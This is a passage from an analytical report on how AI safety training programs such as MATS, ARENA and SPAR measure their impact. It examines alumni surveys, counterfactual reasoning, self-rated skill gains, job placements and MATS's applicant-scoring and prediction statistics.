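The 2024 survey also asked alumni how MATS had contributed to their publications and other outcomes. The replies that MATS quotes show that alumni could tick several answers, including that "possibly" or "probably" no version of the outcome would have happened without MATS, that MATS sped it up by less or more than six months, and that MATS improved its quality. One alumnus who had organized two conferences answered that they probably would not have happened without MATS, and also that MATS had sped them up both by less than six months and by more than six months.

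In MATS's best-known figure from these questions, 78% of respondents said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the program. Another 10% said MATS sped up publication by more than six months, and 14% said it did so by one to six months. These groups must overlap a little, because the shares add up to 102%. Only 8% said MATS made their publication much better.

The 78% is presumably a share of the 49 or so respondents who had published alignment research, since it can't be a share of all 72 when only 68% had published any. That makes about 38 people, or just over half of all respondents.

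MATS also reports "possibly" and "probably" as one figure, although they are very different claims. Suppose "possibly" means a 30% chance that the publication would not exist and "probably" means 75%. If all 38 people had answered "possibly", about 23% of the publications would exist because of MATS. If all had answered "probably", the share would be about 59%. MATS could narrow this range by publishing the two answers separately.

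Even a confident answer of "probably" applies only to one piece of work. A paper that a fellow wrote with a MATS mentor, on the mentor's agenda, would almost certainly not exist without MATS, but the fellow might have written a different paper elsewhere in those months. To estimate its effect on research output, MATS would need to ask how much alignment research the fellow would have produced in total without the program.

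For jobs, 8% of alumni said that MATS had not contributed to their progress through the hiring rounds. MATS increased the research or technical skills of 49% and gave 38% "legible career capital", meaning credentials that an employer can easily recognize. The 2025 survey asked a similar question about how MATS had helped:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
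| Strengthened résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections from MATS | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

This table suggests that alumni value skills and credentials about equally, as they roughly did in 2024. Skills rank first, but the gap between 32 and 30 is too small to matter. MATS instead concludes that connections and credentials dominate and that alumni name skills less often. Whether alumni gain skills or credentials matters for the field because a new skill can improve someone's research wherever they work, while a stronger résumé may mainly help them get a job that someone else would have filled.

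In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, while 72% said the same of mentorship. 63% had met a research collaborator there. Someone working alone on a grant would have found these benefits hard to get, though another fellowship or a shared office might have provided them.

MATS also asked alumni about harm. Many reported none, but one thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine-learning job, and another thought they would have spent more time learning to code. A third said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and were unsure whether the change was good. One person said the experience was slightly negative overall and slowed their involvement in the field. MATS did not publish a count of such answers, so they show only that the program can have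 a negative effect on some people.

### Asking before the program starts

At the start of its winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked fellows to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…" by choosing a category. Eight of the 63 fellows in the cohort chose mentored alignment research, including four undergraduates and three graduate students. In their written comments, many fellows mentioned coursework, independent research or technical jobs outside safety.

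This is better evidence than the alumni survey in one respect, because the fellows answered before MATS had taught them anything or introduced them to anyone, and many would have clearly remembered their other plans and applications. Judging by their answers, few expected to have a mentor in alignment that winter, so for most of them MATS probably added mentored research.

The answers don't show that the fellows would have stayed out of the field. A student who would have taken courses that winter might have joined a fellowship the next summer, and independent research could have led to the same job more slowly. The survey's categories cover a single winter, so they can't capture these later paths. MATS could ask incoming fellows how likely they would be to work in alignment one, two and five years later without the program, then ask again after the program to see how much their estimates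 changed.

### Why the answers err

Gratitude is the most obvious source of error in the later surveys. MATS paid these people, housed many of them, introduced them to friends and collaborators, and then asked them whether it had helped. Some alumni still benefit from its name on their résumé or may need another reference from their mentor. They also know that good answers help the program raise money. This can bias the results without anyone lying, because choosing "probably" over "possibly" is a judgment call that goodwill can easily influence.

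Hindsight makes the path someone took look more necessary than it was. An alumnus can trace a job back to a paper, the paper to a mentor and the mentor to MATS. Those links are real, but other paths might have led to a similar job, and alumni can't remember paths they didn't take. MATS acknowledged a related problem when it used alumni answers to set its stipend. Alumni who already know how valuable the program was may name a lower stipend than they would have accepted at the time, and people for whom the stipend was too low never became alumni.

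Even a careful and honest MATS alumnus usually doesn't know whether another program would have accepted them, which employer would have answered their email, or when they would have given up. Applicants whom MATS rejected did find out, so their careers are better evidence of what would have happened without the program than any answer from an alumnus.

Participants can also underestimate a program's effect. A fellow who thinks they got a job on merit may not know that their mentor recommended them privately. An ambitious person may underrate how much the program's reputation helped. Self-reports therefore don't give a strict upper bound, although the unsigned analysis treats the 2025 survey as evidence of the "upper-bound of MATS impact". Self-reports are still more likely to be too high than too low.

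In 2024, 30% of alumni said they would have attended MATS without a stipend, which is ambiguous evidence about the program's effect. Some of them probably found the mentorship and community so valuable that pay hardly mattered, which would suggest a large effect. Others were probably determined or wealthy enough to find their own way into alignment research, which would suggest a small one.

Self-reports are still useful for learning how a program helps and for choosing cases to investigate. If an alumnus says they met their co-founder at MATS, an evaluator can ask the co-founder how else the two might have met. Answers that go against the respondent's likely bias also deserve more weight. When 8% of respondents tell the program it did nothing for their job search, they have little reason to exaggerate.

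### Acceleration and conversion

Ryan Kidd, co-founder and chief executive of MATS, argues that MATS should emphasize acceleration over conversion. A program accelerates someone if they would have entered the field later anyway, and converts them if they would never have entered. He reasons that researchers take a long time to train, often need an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors, and may drop out along the way. In 2026 he added that MATS's main goal is to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants even though some would be hired eventually.

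If he is right, a survey of where people work several years later will miss most of the effect. For example, 80 of 100 fellows might enter the field as soon as the program ends, when without it 70 of them would have entered six months later and ten never would have. The program then raises the share in the field by 80 percentage points after three months, but by only ten after a year.

Counting researcher-months avoids this dependence on the date. Let *A*ₜ and *C*ₜ be the shares of fellows in the field in month *t* with and without the program. The average gain per fellow is the sum of *A*ₜ − *C*ₜ over all the months that matter. In the example, if everyone who enters the field stays, acceleration adds 70 × 6 = 420 researcher-months. Conversion adds 10 × 60 = 600 over five years but only 240 over two, so acceleration matters more to someone who thinks the next two years are decisive. Kidd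 expects very advanced AI within a few years, which helps explain his emphasis.

The 2024 survey offers a rough test with real answers. It asked about publications and not about when people entered the field, so the calculation has to treat a month gained on a publication as a month gained in research. MATS's categories also don't give exact durations. Per 100 people to whom the percentages apply, the 10% and 14% amount to:

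| Assumed gain for "more than 6 months" | Assumed gain for "1–6 months" | Total per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 74 months |
| 9 months | 3.5 months | 139 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 204 months |

The reported acceleration comes to between 0.7 and 2.0 months per person. That is modest for a program that took each fellow about two months of full-time work, though they spent much of that time on research. Over five years, three people who would otherwise never have entered the field would add 180 months, more than the middle estimate of the acceleration for all hundred fellows.

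Kidd could still be right despite these answers. Someone who thought their paper would never have existed had no reason to say that MATS sped it up, so much of the acceleration may be hidden in the 78%. MATS might also speed up careers more than papers, for example by helping someone leave a job they would otherwise have kept for another year. But the published survey doesn't show the large acceleration that his argument depends on. MATS could test his argument by asking alumni when they would otherwise have started their first full-time role in the field, and by comparing their actual start dates with those of similar rejected applicants.

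Kidd also thinks the right comparison for MATS and similar programs is a world in which junior researchers apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. That comparison is reasonable for judging whether fellowships as a whole are worth having, but too favorable for judging MATS alone, since participants could now join other fellowships instead.

His other argument is that strong applicants would go elsewhere if they had a better option, such as a job offer from a leading safety organization. Their choice is good evidence that they expected MATS to be their best option, but it doesn't show how much better it was than the next best. Someone with places at two good fellowships will choose the better one even if it would put them only a few weeks ahead.

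### Apollo Research and Timaeus

Averages per fellow can obscure a program's most important results if a few alumni start organizations. MATS reports that 10% of alumni have co-founded active AI safety startups and that alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives in total. It gives two of these organizations as its main examples of counterfactual impact.

In the 2024 survey, one respondent wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". MATS has since attributed the statement to Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior such as deception. Jesse Hoogland made a weaker claim about Timaeus, which studies how the internal structure of neural networks develops during training. He thought something like its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that "we probably accelerated it by more than a year".

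Founders can better judge what would have happened without the program than most alumni can, because they know how they met their colleagues and whether they planned to start an organization before the program. Hobbhahn's claim is also specific enough for an evaluator to check with others who were there.

Even if it is true that "Apollo would not exist", Hobbhahn and his colleagues might have done similar research at another organization, or someone else might have founded one to meet the same need. Hoogland's statement is less open to this objection because it covers the agenda as well as the organization. It is less clear whom he credits for the extra year, since "we" could mean MATS or the people who went on to build Timaeus.

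The effect could be large either way. If an organization with ten researchers starts a year earlier, it gains up to 120 researcher-months, nearly as much as the middle estimate for 100 fellows' publications. The gain to the field is smaller if those ten people would have spent the year on other alignment research. MATS selected these two statements because they are impressive, so an evaluator can't generalize from them to the other organizations its alumni founded. A fair estimate would require asking all the founders the same questions, including those whose organizations failed.

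### Looking people up instead of asking them

An evaluator can avoid survey non-response by using public records to find where people work. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay describes a dataset of 647 LinkedIn profiles of current fellows and alumni from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. The dataset probably dates from around the start of 2026, because a commenter compares it with the 446 alumni MATS claimed at that time.

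In a preliminary analysis, Clay estimated that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He produced this figure quickly and calls it directional. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment, without a formal definition, to decide who counted as working in AI safety. He separately estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams. The MATS surveys contain little information about this group.

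The close match with MATS's own 80% provides limited reassurance, because Clay could find only alumni who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, by his estimate a third to a half of the total. If they are half, between 40% and 90% of all alumni could be working in AI safety, depending on how many of the others do. If they are a third, the range is 27% to 93%. His method doesn't rely on survey replies, but its coverage is no better than that of MATS's 2024 survey.

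The missing people probably differ from those he found. As the commenter suggests, someone who has left AI safety may stop listing a fellowship that means little to their new employer, which would make the 80% too high. A senior researcher may also stop listing it to avoid unwanted messages, which would make the 80% too low, but the commenter thinks this is less common.

The dataset is more informative about how people move between programs. Of the 647 people, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, with 12.4% doing one before and 11.1% after. At MATS, 15.1% had done one before and 6.9% went on to another. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, 9.5% had done one before and 20.2% went on to another. Clay found 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR and seven between MATS and ARENA.

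These figures are probably underestimates, because people are less likely to list a junior program once they have completed a more prestigious one, and current fellows have not yet had a chance to do another. Repeat fellowships can inflate placement rates, since an evaluator could count someone in a second fellowship as working in AI safety while they are still in training. Clay thinks it inefficient that more than 10% of fellows go on to another fellowship, but some people may need six months of support to change careers instead of three.

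A program could improve on Clay's method by taking its own list of attendees and searching for each person by name. People who had deleted MATS from their profiles would then stay in the sample, and the evaluator could report anyone they couldn't find as a separate category. Clay calls the counterfactual the "Golden Egg", but his dataset can't provide it because it includes nobody the fellowships rejected.

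## Skill gains and next steps: what ARENA and SPAR report

MATS surveys alumni about a program that may have ended years earlier. ARENA surveys its participants just before the course and again on the last day, so it can compare two answers from the same person about five weeks apart. It has published a report on each round since autumn 2024. SPAR is many times larger but has published much less.

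### ARENA's four goals

ARENA judges each round by whether it found strong participants, taught them the skills, connected them to the field and sped up their move into it. For ARENA 7.0, which ran from January 5 to February 6, 2026, ARENA says it surveyed all 29 participants twice. Most answers are scores out of 10. On the skill questions, 1 means a complete beginner and 10 a complete expert.

| Goal | What ARENA measured | When | Result for ARENA 7.0 |
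|---|---|---|---|
| Find strong participants | Applications, backgrounds, a coding test, interviews | Before the course | About 370 applications for 30 places |
| Teach them | Self-rated skill | Before and after | Up 3.0 to 3.4 points in each main subject |
| Connect them to the field | Value of being based in the shared office | After | 9.9 out of 10 |
| Speed up their careers | Confidence that AI safety is the right field | Before and after | From 8.3 to 8.7 |
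| | Job plans | After | 4 in hiring processes, no confirmed offers reported |

The coding test, a set of short programming puzzles like those in job interviews, is the only test of skill in this list, and ARENA publishes no scores from it. As evidence of quality, ARENA gives participants' backgrounds (seven of the 29 had a PhD or were working on one) and their own starting scores, such as 4.9 for PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks.

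ARENA is inconsistent about what those starting scores mean. When they were higher than usual in 7.0, it took this as a sign of an unusually strong group. When they fell in 8.0, it suggested that the many academics from other fields in that group were more aware of what they didn't know. If both explanations are right, the scores are not much use for judging how good the participants are.

People liked working in the office, and 26 of the 29 gave it a 10. That score doesn't measure whether they met anyone they later worked with. When ARENA asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, 12 named personal connections and 14 named skills or knowledge. ARENA could ask them six months later how many of those connections had led to a shared project or a referral.

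### Self-rated skill

ARENA has asked about the same three subjects on the same scale since its fifth round. (In 4.0, it asked about skills only at the end and used a seven-point scale.)

| Subject | 5.0 (spring 2025) | 6.0 (autumn 2025) | 7.0 (winter 2026) | 8.0 (early summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
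| Evaluations | 3.9 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |

The gains are fairly steady, at 2.4 to 3.6 points. Final scores were highest in 7.0, which ARENA calls the best results under its current staff. However, 7.0 participants also started higher in two of the three subjects, and their average gain was 3.2 points, the same as in ARENA's results for 5.0. The figures for 6.0 are less certain because ARENA also gives lower starting scores of 3.4 for interpretability and 3.9 for evaluations. Those match the 5.0 scores exactly, so they are probably left over from the earlier report.

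ARENA also asks participants how confident they are at specific tasks. In ARENA 7.0, confidence in building an agent with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, rose from 5.5 to 9.0. Confidence in finding a circuit, a part of a neural network that does a particular job, rose from 4.2 to 8.7. These ratings are easier to interpret than a general score because someone who has just built a PPO agent knows they did it. They are still self-ratings, though, and participants did the exercises with a partner and with teaching assistants in the room.

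A before-and-after comparison assumes that participants' skills would not have changed without the course. That is reasonable for skills like these, because few people who couldn't build a PPO agent in early January would have taught themselves to do it by early February alongside a job or a degree. If the ratings reflect real skill, most of the change is probably due to the course.

The same assumption doesn't hold for careers. ARENA selects people partly for how likely they are to go into AI safety, and many of them already planned to change jobs before they arrived. Without the course, some would have spent those five weeks applying for jobs. Hiring also takes months, so an offer that arrives during the course may come from an application made long before it.

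Even for skills, the effect may shrink with time. Participants in 7.0 estimated they would have needed 9.4 weeks to learn alone what ARENA taught in four, so the course saved them about five weeks. Estimates from the other rounds range from 9.3 to 10.8 weeks. Someone who would have studied alone could therefore have caught up within a few months. But one participant in 8.0 said the main benefit was not speed, and that ARENA "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". For someone who would never have finished the material alone, the effect could last much longer.

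The estimates for each subject also show that self-rated skill can rise a lot even when the program's effect is small. In ARENA 8.0, scores for evaluations rose by 3.6 points, the most of the three subjects, but participants thought they could have learned that week's material alone in 1.3 weeks. Scores for reinforcement learning rose by 3.0 points, and participants thought that material would have taken them 3.3 weeks alone. By these estimates, ARENA saved them about two days of full-time study on evaluations and more than two weeks on reinforcement learning.

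### When people change how they judge themselves

A self-rating depends on a person's skill and on their idea of what a beginner or an expert is, and a good course changes both. Suppose a participant rates their interpretability skill 4 before the course. Five weeks later, they know how much there is to learn and would give their earlier self a 2. If they now rate themselves 6, the survey records a gain of two points, but by their new standard they gained four.

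Some participants in ARENA 6.0 made this point themselves. ARENA connects it with the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill in something to overrate their ability. People can also underrate themselves. A physicist who starts out intimidated may give themselves a 3, then a 7 at the end after discovering that they already knew much of the mathematics. Part of that gain is confidence. Participants may also rate themselves generously on the last day of a course they enjoyed, when the material is fresh and they haven't yet tried to use it alone.

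Since ARENA 7.0, the program has asked participants on the last day how accurately they rated themselves at the start. In 7.0, about equal numbers said their ratings had been too high, too low or about right. In 8.0, most said about right, a sizable minority said too low, and two said too high. If those memories are correct, the starting scores in 8.0 were slightly too low, so the recorded gains were slightly too large.

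ARENA doesn't ask how large the errors were. It could have participants rate their earlier skill again on the same 10-point scale, though this would rely on memory. A practical test before and after the course would be better, such as repairing a broken training program in an hour without help. The two versions of the test would have to be equally hard, and graders shouldn't know which attempt came first. Repeating the admission test wouldn't work as well, because its general programming puzzles cover little of what ARENA teaches.

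### Offers, applications and intentions

On the last day of the program, ARENA asks participants about jobs in AI safety. It groups their answers slightly differently across its reports, and in ARENA 6.0 one person with an offer was also applying or planning to apply.

| Round | Finished the course | Confirmed jobs | In a hiring process | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 33 | 4 | not reported | 24 |
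| 5.0 | 28 | 8 | not reported | 19 |
| 6.0 | 27 | 4 | at least 2 | 23 |
| 7.0 | 29 | none reported | 4 | 24 |
| 8.0 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 13 |

That makes 22 confirmed jobs among 143 people, and at least half of the offers came before the course. All six people with jobs in 8.0 had their offers before they started, as did most of the eight in 5.0. ARENA doesn't give the timing for 4.0 or 6.0. When ARENA announced the four jobs from 4.0, a reader asked how anyone could get through a full hiring process in four weeks, and what would have happened otherwise. The people hired may already have had their offers, like most of those in 5.0.

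The course could still have helped these people in ways that a count of jobs can't measure. ARENA says that those with offers in 5.0 mostly came because the material would help them do their new jobs better.

ARENA has better evidence of an effect for the two people in ARENA 8.0 who said they were in a hiring process because of their time at ARENA or in its shared office. ARENA calls these "counterfactual placements", which is premature. Both people were still candidates in June, and either might have found a similar job another way.

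Stated intentions are even weaker evidence. Nearly everyone in ARENA 7.0 was applying for jobs or planned to, as one would expect, since the program admits people who seem likely to pursue AI safety. The survey would be more informative if it asked how many applications people had sent before the course and how many since.

ARENA has used the same questions about enjoyment and career fit in all five rounds:

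| Round | Overall enjoyment | Confidence that AI safety is the right field |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 9.1 | 7.7 → 8.2 |
| 5.0 | 9.3 | 7.9 → 8.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.9 | 7.7 → 8.4 |
| 7.0 | 9.7 | 8.3 → 8.7 |
| 8.0 | 8.8 | 7.4 → 8.7 |

The enjoyment score for 6.0 comes from that round's report, but ARENA later gave it as 8.7. Enjoyment fell by almost a point in 8.0, while confidence in the field rose more than in any other round. A less enjoyable course can apparently do more to settle participants' plans, although those in 8.0 also started out less sure and had more room to rise.

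ARENA reasonably counts a fall in confidence as useful too, because people benefit from finding out that a career doesn't suit them. Two of the 33 participants in ARENA 4.0 became less confident. But the average is a poor measure of this benefit, because rises and falls cancel out, although participants may learn something important either way. ARENA's newer question on career goals avoids this problem. In ARENA 8.0, 18 of 26 people said their goals had shifted at least partly, and four called the change significant.

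None of the five reports includes a follow-up months later, and ARENA does not appear to have published an alumni survey. Its call for applicants to 8.0 lists places where alumni have gone, including Apollo Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, which measures what AI models can do, but gives no numbers. One participant in 5.0 already knew enough reinforcement learning to give a guest talk on it during the round, and by the next round she was a researcher at Google DeepMind. She would count as a success on any list of alumni jobs, but ARENA may have had little to do with her getting the job.

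All 88 participants in rounds 4.0 to 6.0 finished at least a year ago. ARENA could ask each of them what they did next and look up those who don't reply.

### SPAR's papers and projects

SPAR's public record is mostly totals and examples. The autumn 2025 round had 80 projects and 309 fellows in 55 countries, according to a copy of Kairos's home page on another website. A reposted Kairos job advert lists more than 400 participants and 130 mentors, probably for a later round.

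For one of its closing online demo days, SPAR advertised more than 40 projects on topics from stealing a model's weights through its hardware to AI development in China. SPAR (2025) also says that spring 2025 projects won hackathons and were accepted at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, but doesn't say how many.

SPAR claims that most of its projects lead to papers or preprints, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. The copy of its home page lists more than 800 people supported and more than 50 publications. The autumn 2025 round had about four fellows per project. If earlier rounds were similar, 800 people would mean about 200 projects, or roughly one publication for every four projects. Excluding the autumn round, whose fellows may not have had time to publish, raises the ratio of publications to projects to about 40%.

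The claim could still be true. Kairos may have left preprints out of the 50, or stopped updating the number, and earlier teams may have been larger. SPAR publishes its list of projects, so an outsider could search for a paper from each project in one completed round and report what share had produced one after a year. Knowing how many fellows were authors would also help, since one paper from a team of four can give four people a publication.

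### The 80 people Kairos found

Kairos's count of around 80 people in full-time AI safety jobs is the closest thing SPAR has to a career follow-up. It is probably an undercount, because the staff who checked the AI agent's results could remove people it had wrongly included but were less likely to notice people it had missed. Kairos also set what it calls a relatively high bar for which organizations counted.

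Kairos found the 80 people by searching the records of all its programs, so they are not all from SPAR. The other programs include Pathfinder, which supports people who run university groups. Kairos gives no breakdown by program and no total number of participants. The copied home page lists more than 800 people supported through SPAR and 120 university organizers. If these were the right totals, about 9% would have taken such jobs, but the true share is probably lower because SPAR has since grown. This share isn't comparable with MATS's 75%, because many of Kairos's participants are students with years of study left, and Kairos counts only full-time roles at organizations that meet its standards.

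Kairos also says that its most promising participants (for SPAR, perhaps the top 10%) now take about five to nine months to start having an impact, compared with its earlier estimate of one to three years. Kairos thinks the main reason is that people feel more urgency and are more willing to drop out of university or leave a well-paid job. If so, many of them would also have moved faster without Kairos. This is good for the field, but each program may now speed people up by less.

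Kairos does not appear to have published the results of its before-and-after surveys. Even a simple table like ARENA's would show whether fellows' skills or plans changed during SPAR.

### Research output from a bootcamp, and who counts it

One week of project work leaves little time for a paper. ARENA 4.0 highlighted two of its final projects and hoped to help more of them get published. In ARENA 7.0, only two of the 29 participants listed their project among the most valuable things they gained.

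Any effect on research should appear later, when alumni join a research program or a team. ARENA alumni might start producing results sooner, or need less help with code. MATS could check its records for this by comparing mentor ratings of fellows who had and hadn't attended ARENA. The comparison would have to account for ARENA choosing people who were already capable.

ARENA's surveys also miss people who use its material elsewhere. The curriculum is public, other groups teach from it, and ARENA said after both 5.0 and 6.0 that it would do more to support them. If hundreds of people learn from the exercises without coming to London, the course's largest contribution to research may be unmeasured.

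When ARENA alumni write papers, they will usually do so at another program, which will count the papers as its own. People also come to ARENA from other programs. In ARENA 8.0, eight of the 26 participants came from AI safety work or fellowships, and some had recently finished another program. MATS attended SPAR's December 2025 career fair, so SPAR is introducing its fellows to a program that may later list them as alumni.

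If someone does SPAR in spring, ARENA in autumn and MATS the next summer, then joins a safety team, all three programs can report the same placement. An accurate total therefore requires matching names across programs. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a shared database of participants and job applicants, which it hopes could also help track the impact of such programs. People will be able to opt out, so Kairos may lose track of some who leave the field.

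Matching names would fix the count of people, but adding up the programs' effects might still give the wrong total. Perhaps this person needed ARENA to get into MATS, and MATS to get the job. The field would then have lost one researcher if either program had closed, so each has an effect of one, and the effects add up to two researchers instead of one. Or perhaps either program alone would have been enough. Closing just one would then have changed nothing, so each has an effect of zero, although the field would have lost a researcher if both had closed. A funder that supports several of these programs therefore has to ask what would happen if it cut each one alone and if it cut several together.

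## How applicants are chosen and what their applications predict

The size of a program's selection effect depends partly on how well it can predict which applicants will succeed. The unsigned analyses of MATS's records provide the most detailed public evidence on how it chooses its fellows.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

For summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. Before that, streams had mostly reviewed their own applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

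| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a language-model screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Got a test, an interview or a ranking from at least one stream | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 6% |

Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks. A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then graded the remaining applications against rubrics. For the empirical track, which 1,683 people chose, MATS combined the grades into a score from 0 to 4:

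score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1 for applicants with direct experience of the streams' topics, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. If each part also runs from 0 to 4, an applicant with a 3 on every part scores 3.0 with direct experience but 2.4 with distant experience. The average among empirical applicants who reached the mentors was 2.46, so relevance alone could move someone from well above that average to slightly below it. This rule favors people who have already done similar work, who may be the most likely to enter the field without MATS.

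About 600 people advanced because of their score. The table's figure of 804 is higher because it includes other tracks and people who got in by other routes. These applicants then chose streams, and each stream ranked the ones it wanted. The 63 people who were ranked but received no offer went on a waitlist.

MATS has since changed its process. For the winter 2027 cohort, empirical applicants take one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical implementation before they choose streams.

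### How closely mentors agreed with the score

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* uses the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the score agrees with the rankings. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that perfectly separated the two groups would give 1.

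Across all empirical applicants, the AUC was 0.82. This figure is partly circular, because mentors rarely saw the applicants whom the score had cut off and so could hardly rank them. Among the 791 empirical applicants who applied to streams, the AUC was 0.68. This probably underestimates the AUC for the whole pool, since most of the weakest applicants were no longer in it. If mentors had reviewed everyone, the AUC would probably have been between the two. If mentors could see the scores, some of the agreement may also come from mentors following them.

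Applicants who advanced despite missing the cutoff provide another check. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked 5 of 14 applicants who had missed the cutoff but scored in the top 10% on a coding test. It concludes that this route added clear value, because mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced normally. But those 14 had an average score of 0.06, while the coding group averaged 2.55, so they were a very weak comparison group. The coding group's rate of 5 in 14 (36%) is higher than the 19% for all empirical applicants in mentor review, but the difference could be chance.

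Mentors also ranked 8 of the 14 people who had missed the cutoff but had trained with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who runs his own selection process. Most of these rankings came through that process. Nanda may have seen abilities that a written application doesn't show, or he may have preferred people he had trained.

A single score can't match every mentor's preferences. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, interpretability streams gave more weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams preferred software engineering and soft skills. Refitting the weights to the mentors' rankings raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71. The refitted formula gave no weight to machine-learning engineering, which makes up half of the technical grade in the original formula.

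### Predicting mentor ratings

Agreement between the score and the mentors shows that the score reflects qualities similar to those mentors look for in an applicant, but not that the people chosen do better work. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* addresses that question by comparing earlier cohorts' applications with the ratings mentors gave during the program, which mostly reflect one overall impression of each fellow.

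The features include coding scores, education and counts of relevant experience. From cohort 8.0 they also include reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. The variance explained is the share of the variation in ratings that a formula using these features can account for. MATS summarizes it as below 25%, but two of the three figures in its table are higher:

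| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained | Expected from unrelated features | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | 9% | about 0% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The last two columns, which are not from MATS, correct for the fact that a formula with many features can fit a small group partly by luck. With *k* features and *n* people, unrelated features would explain *k* ÷ (*n* − 1) of the variance on average. MATS's description suggests five features in cohort 7.0 and nine in the other two. If those counts are right, the 8% for cohort 7.0 is no better than chance. In the later cohorts, the features have some real predictive value, probably because of the reviewers' scores, which were the main addition.

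MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* finds that knowing whether a fellow had a reference from an AI safety organization doesn't improve a prediction of their rating that already uses the reviewers' scores. Before accounting for those scores, the 32 fellows in cohort 9.0 with such a reference had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. Fellows with a reference from an academic in AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one.

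None of these results tests the summer 2026 score, because that cohort had no mentor ratings when MATS did the analysis. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* describes a trial on earlier cohorts of a simplified version that used only counts of experience. This version explained about 5% of the variance in mentor ratings, compared with 17% for the older reviewer scores. It left out most of what goes into the full score, so the trial was not a fair test. The summer program has now finished, and MATS could repeat the comparison with the full scores.

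### The coding test

In cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, applicants took a coding test from CodeSignal, which sells such tests to employers. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Its correlations with mentor ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, in groups of 57, 70 and 71 fellows. MATS calls this contrast a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

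If the test doesn't identify better fellows, rising coding scores are also weak evidence of a better program. MATS staff have cited these scores, along with mentor ratings and job placements, as signs that fellows are becoming technically stronger. They have also pointed to an acceptance rate that fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. A critic from another organization in the field thinks the typical fellow has become worse, because fewer fellows can explain why AI might be an existential risk. Both could be right, since mentors increasingly look for people who can run experiments, and selecting more heavily for one ability can produce a group that is weaker in another.

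### Predicting publications

The same records show how well applications predicted whether a fellow later published. MATS reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, which it calls moderate signal. These figures are in-sample, meaning that MATS tested each formula on the same people it had used to fit it. A formula can pick up accidental patterns in those people, which makes it look more accurate than it is. MATS warns that the figures are probably too high, but doesn't estimate by how much.

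| Cohort | Fellows | Published | Reported AUC | Rough AUC from unrelated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last column is a rough calculation that again assumes five features in the earlier cohorts and nine in the later ones. Formulas fitted to random numbers would do about as well as MATS's, and better in cohort 8.0. If MATS used a method that limits overfitting, random features would have done worse than the table suggests, and MATS's results would be stronger evidence that applications predict outcomes. MATS could check whether they do by fitting the formula on one cohort and testing it on the next.

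The strongest single predictor in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 was the reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record. People who have published before can be expected to be more likely to publish again, with or without MATS. If MATS gave this record more weight when choosing fellows, its publication rate would probably rise even if its effect on their research stayed the same.

### Range restriction

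The comparisons with mentor ratings and publications cover only people MATS admitted, so they suffer from range restriction, which weakens a correlation when a sample includes only a narrow part of the full range. Height matters in basketball, for example, but it may correlate only weakly with pay among professional players because the league has already excluded nearly everyone who isn't tall.

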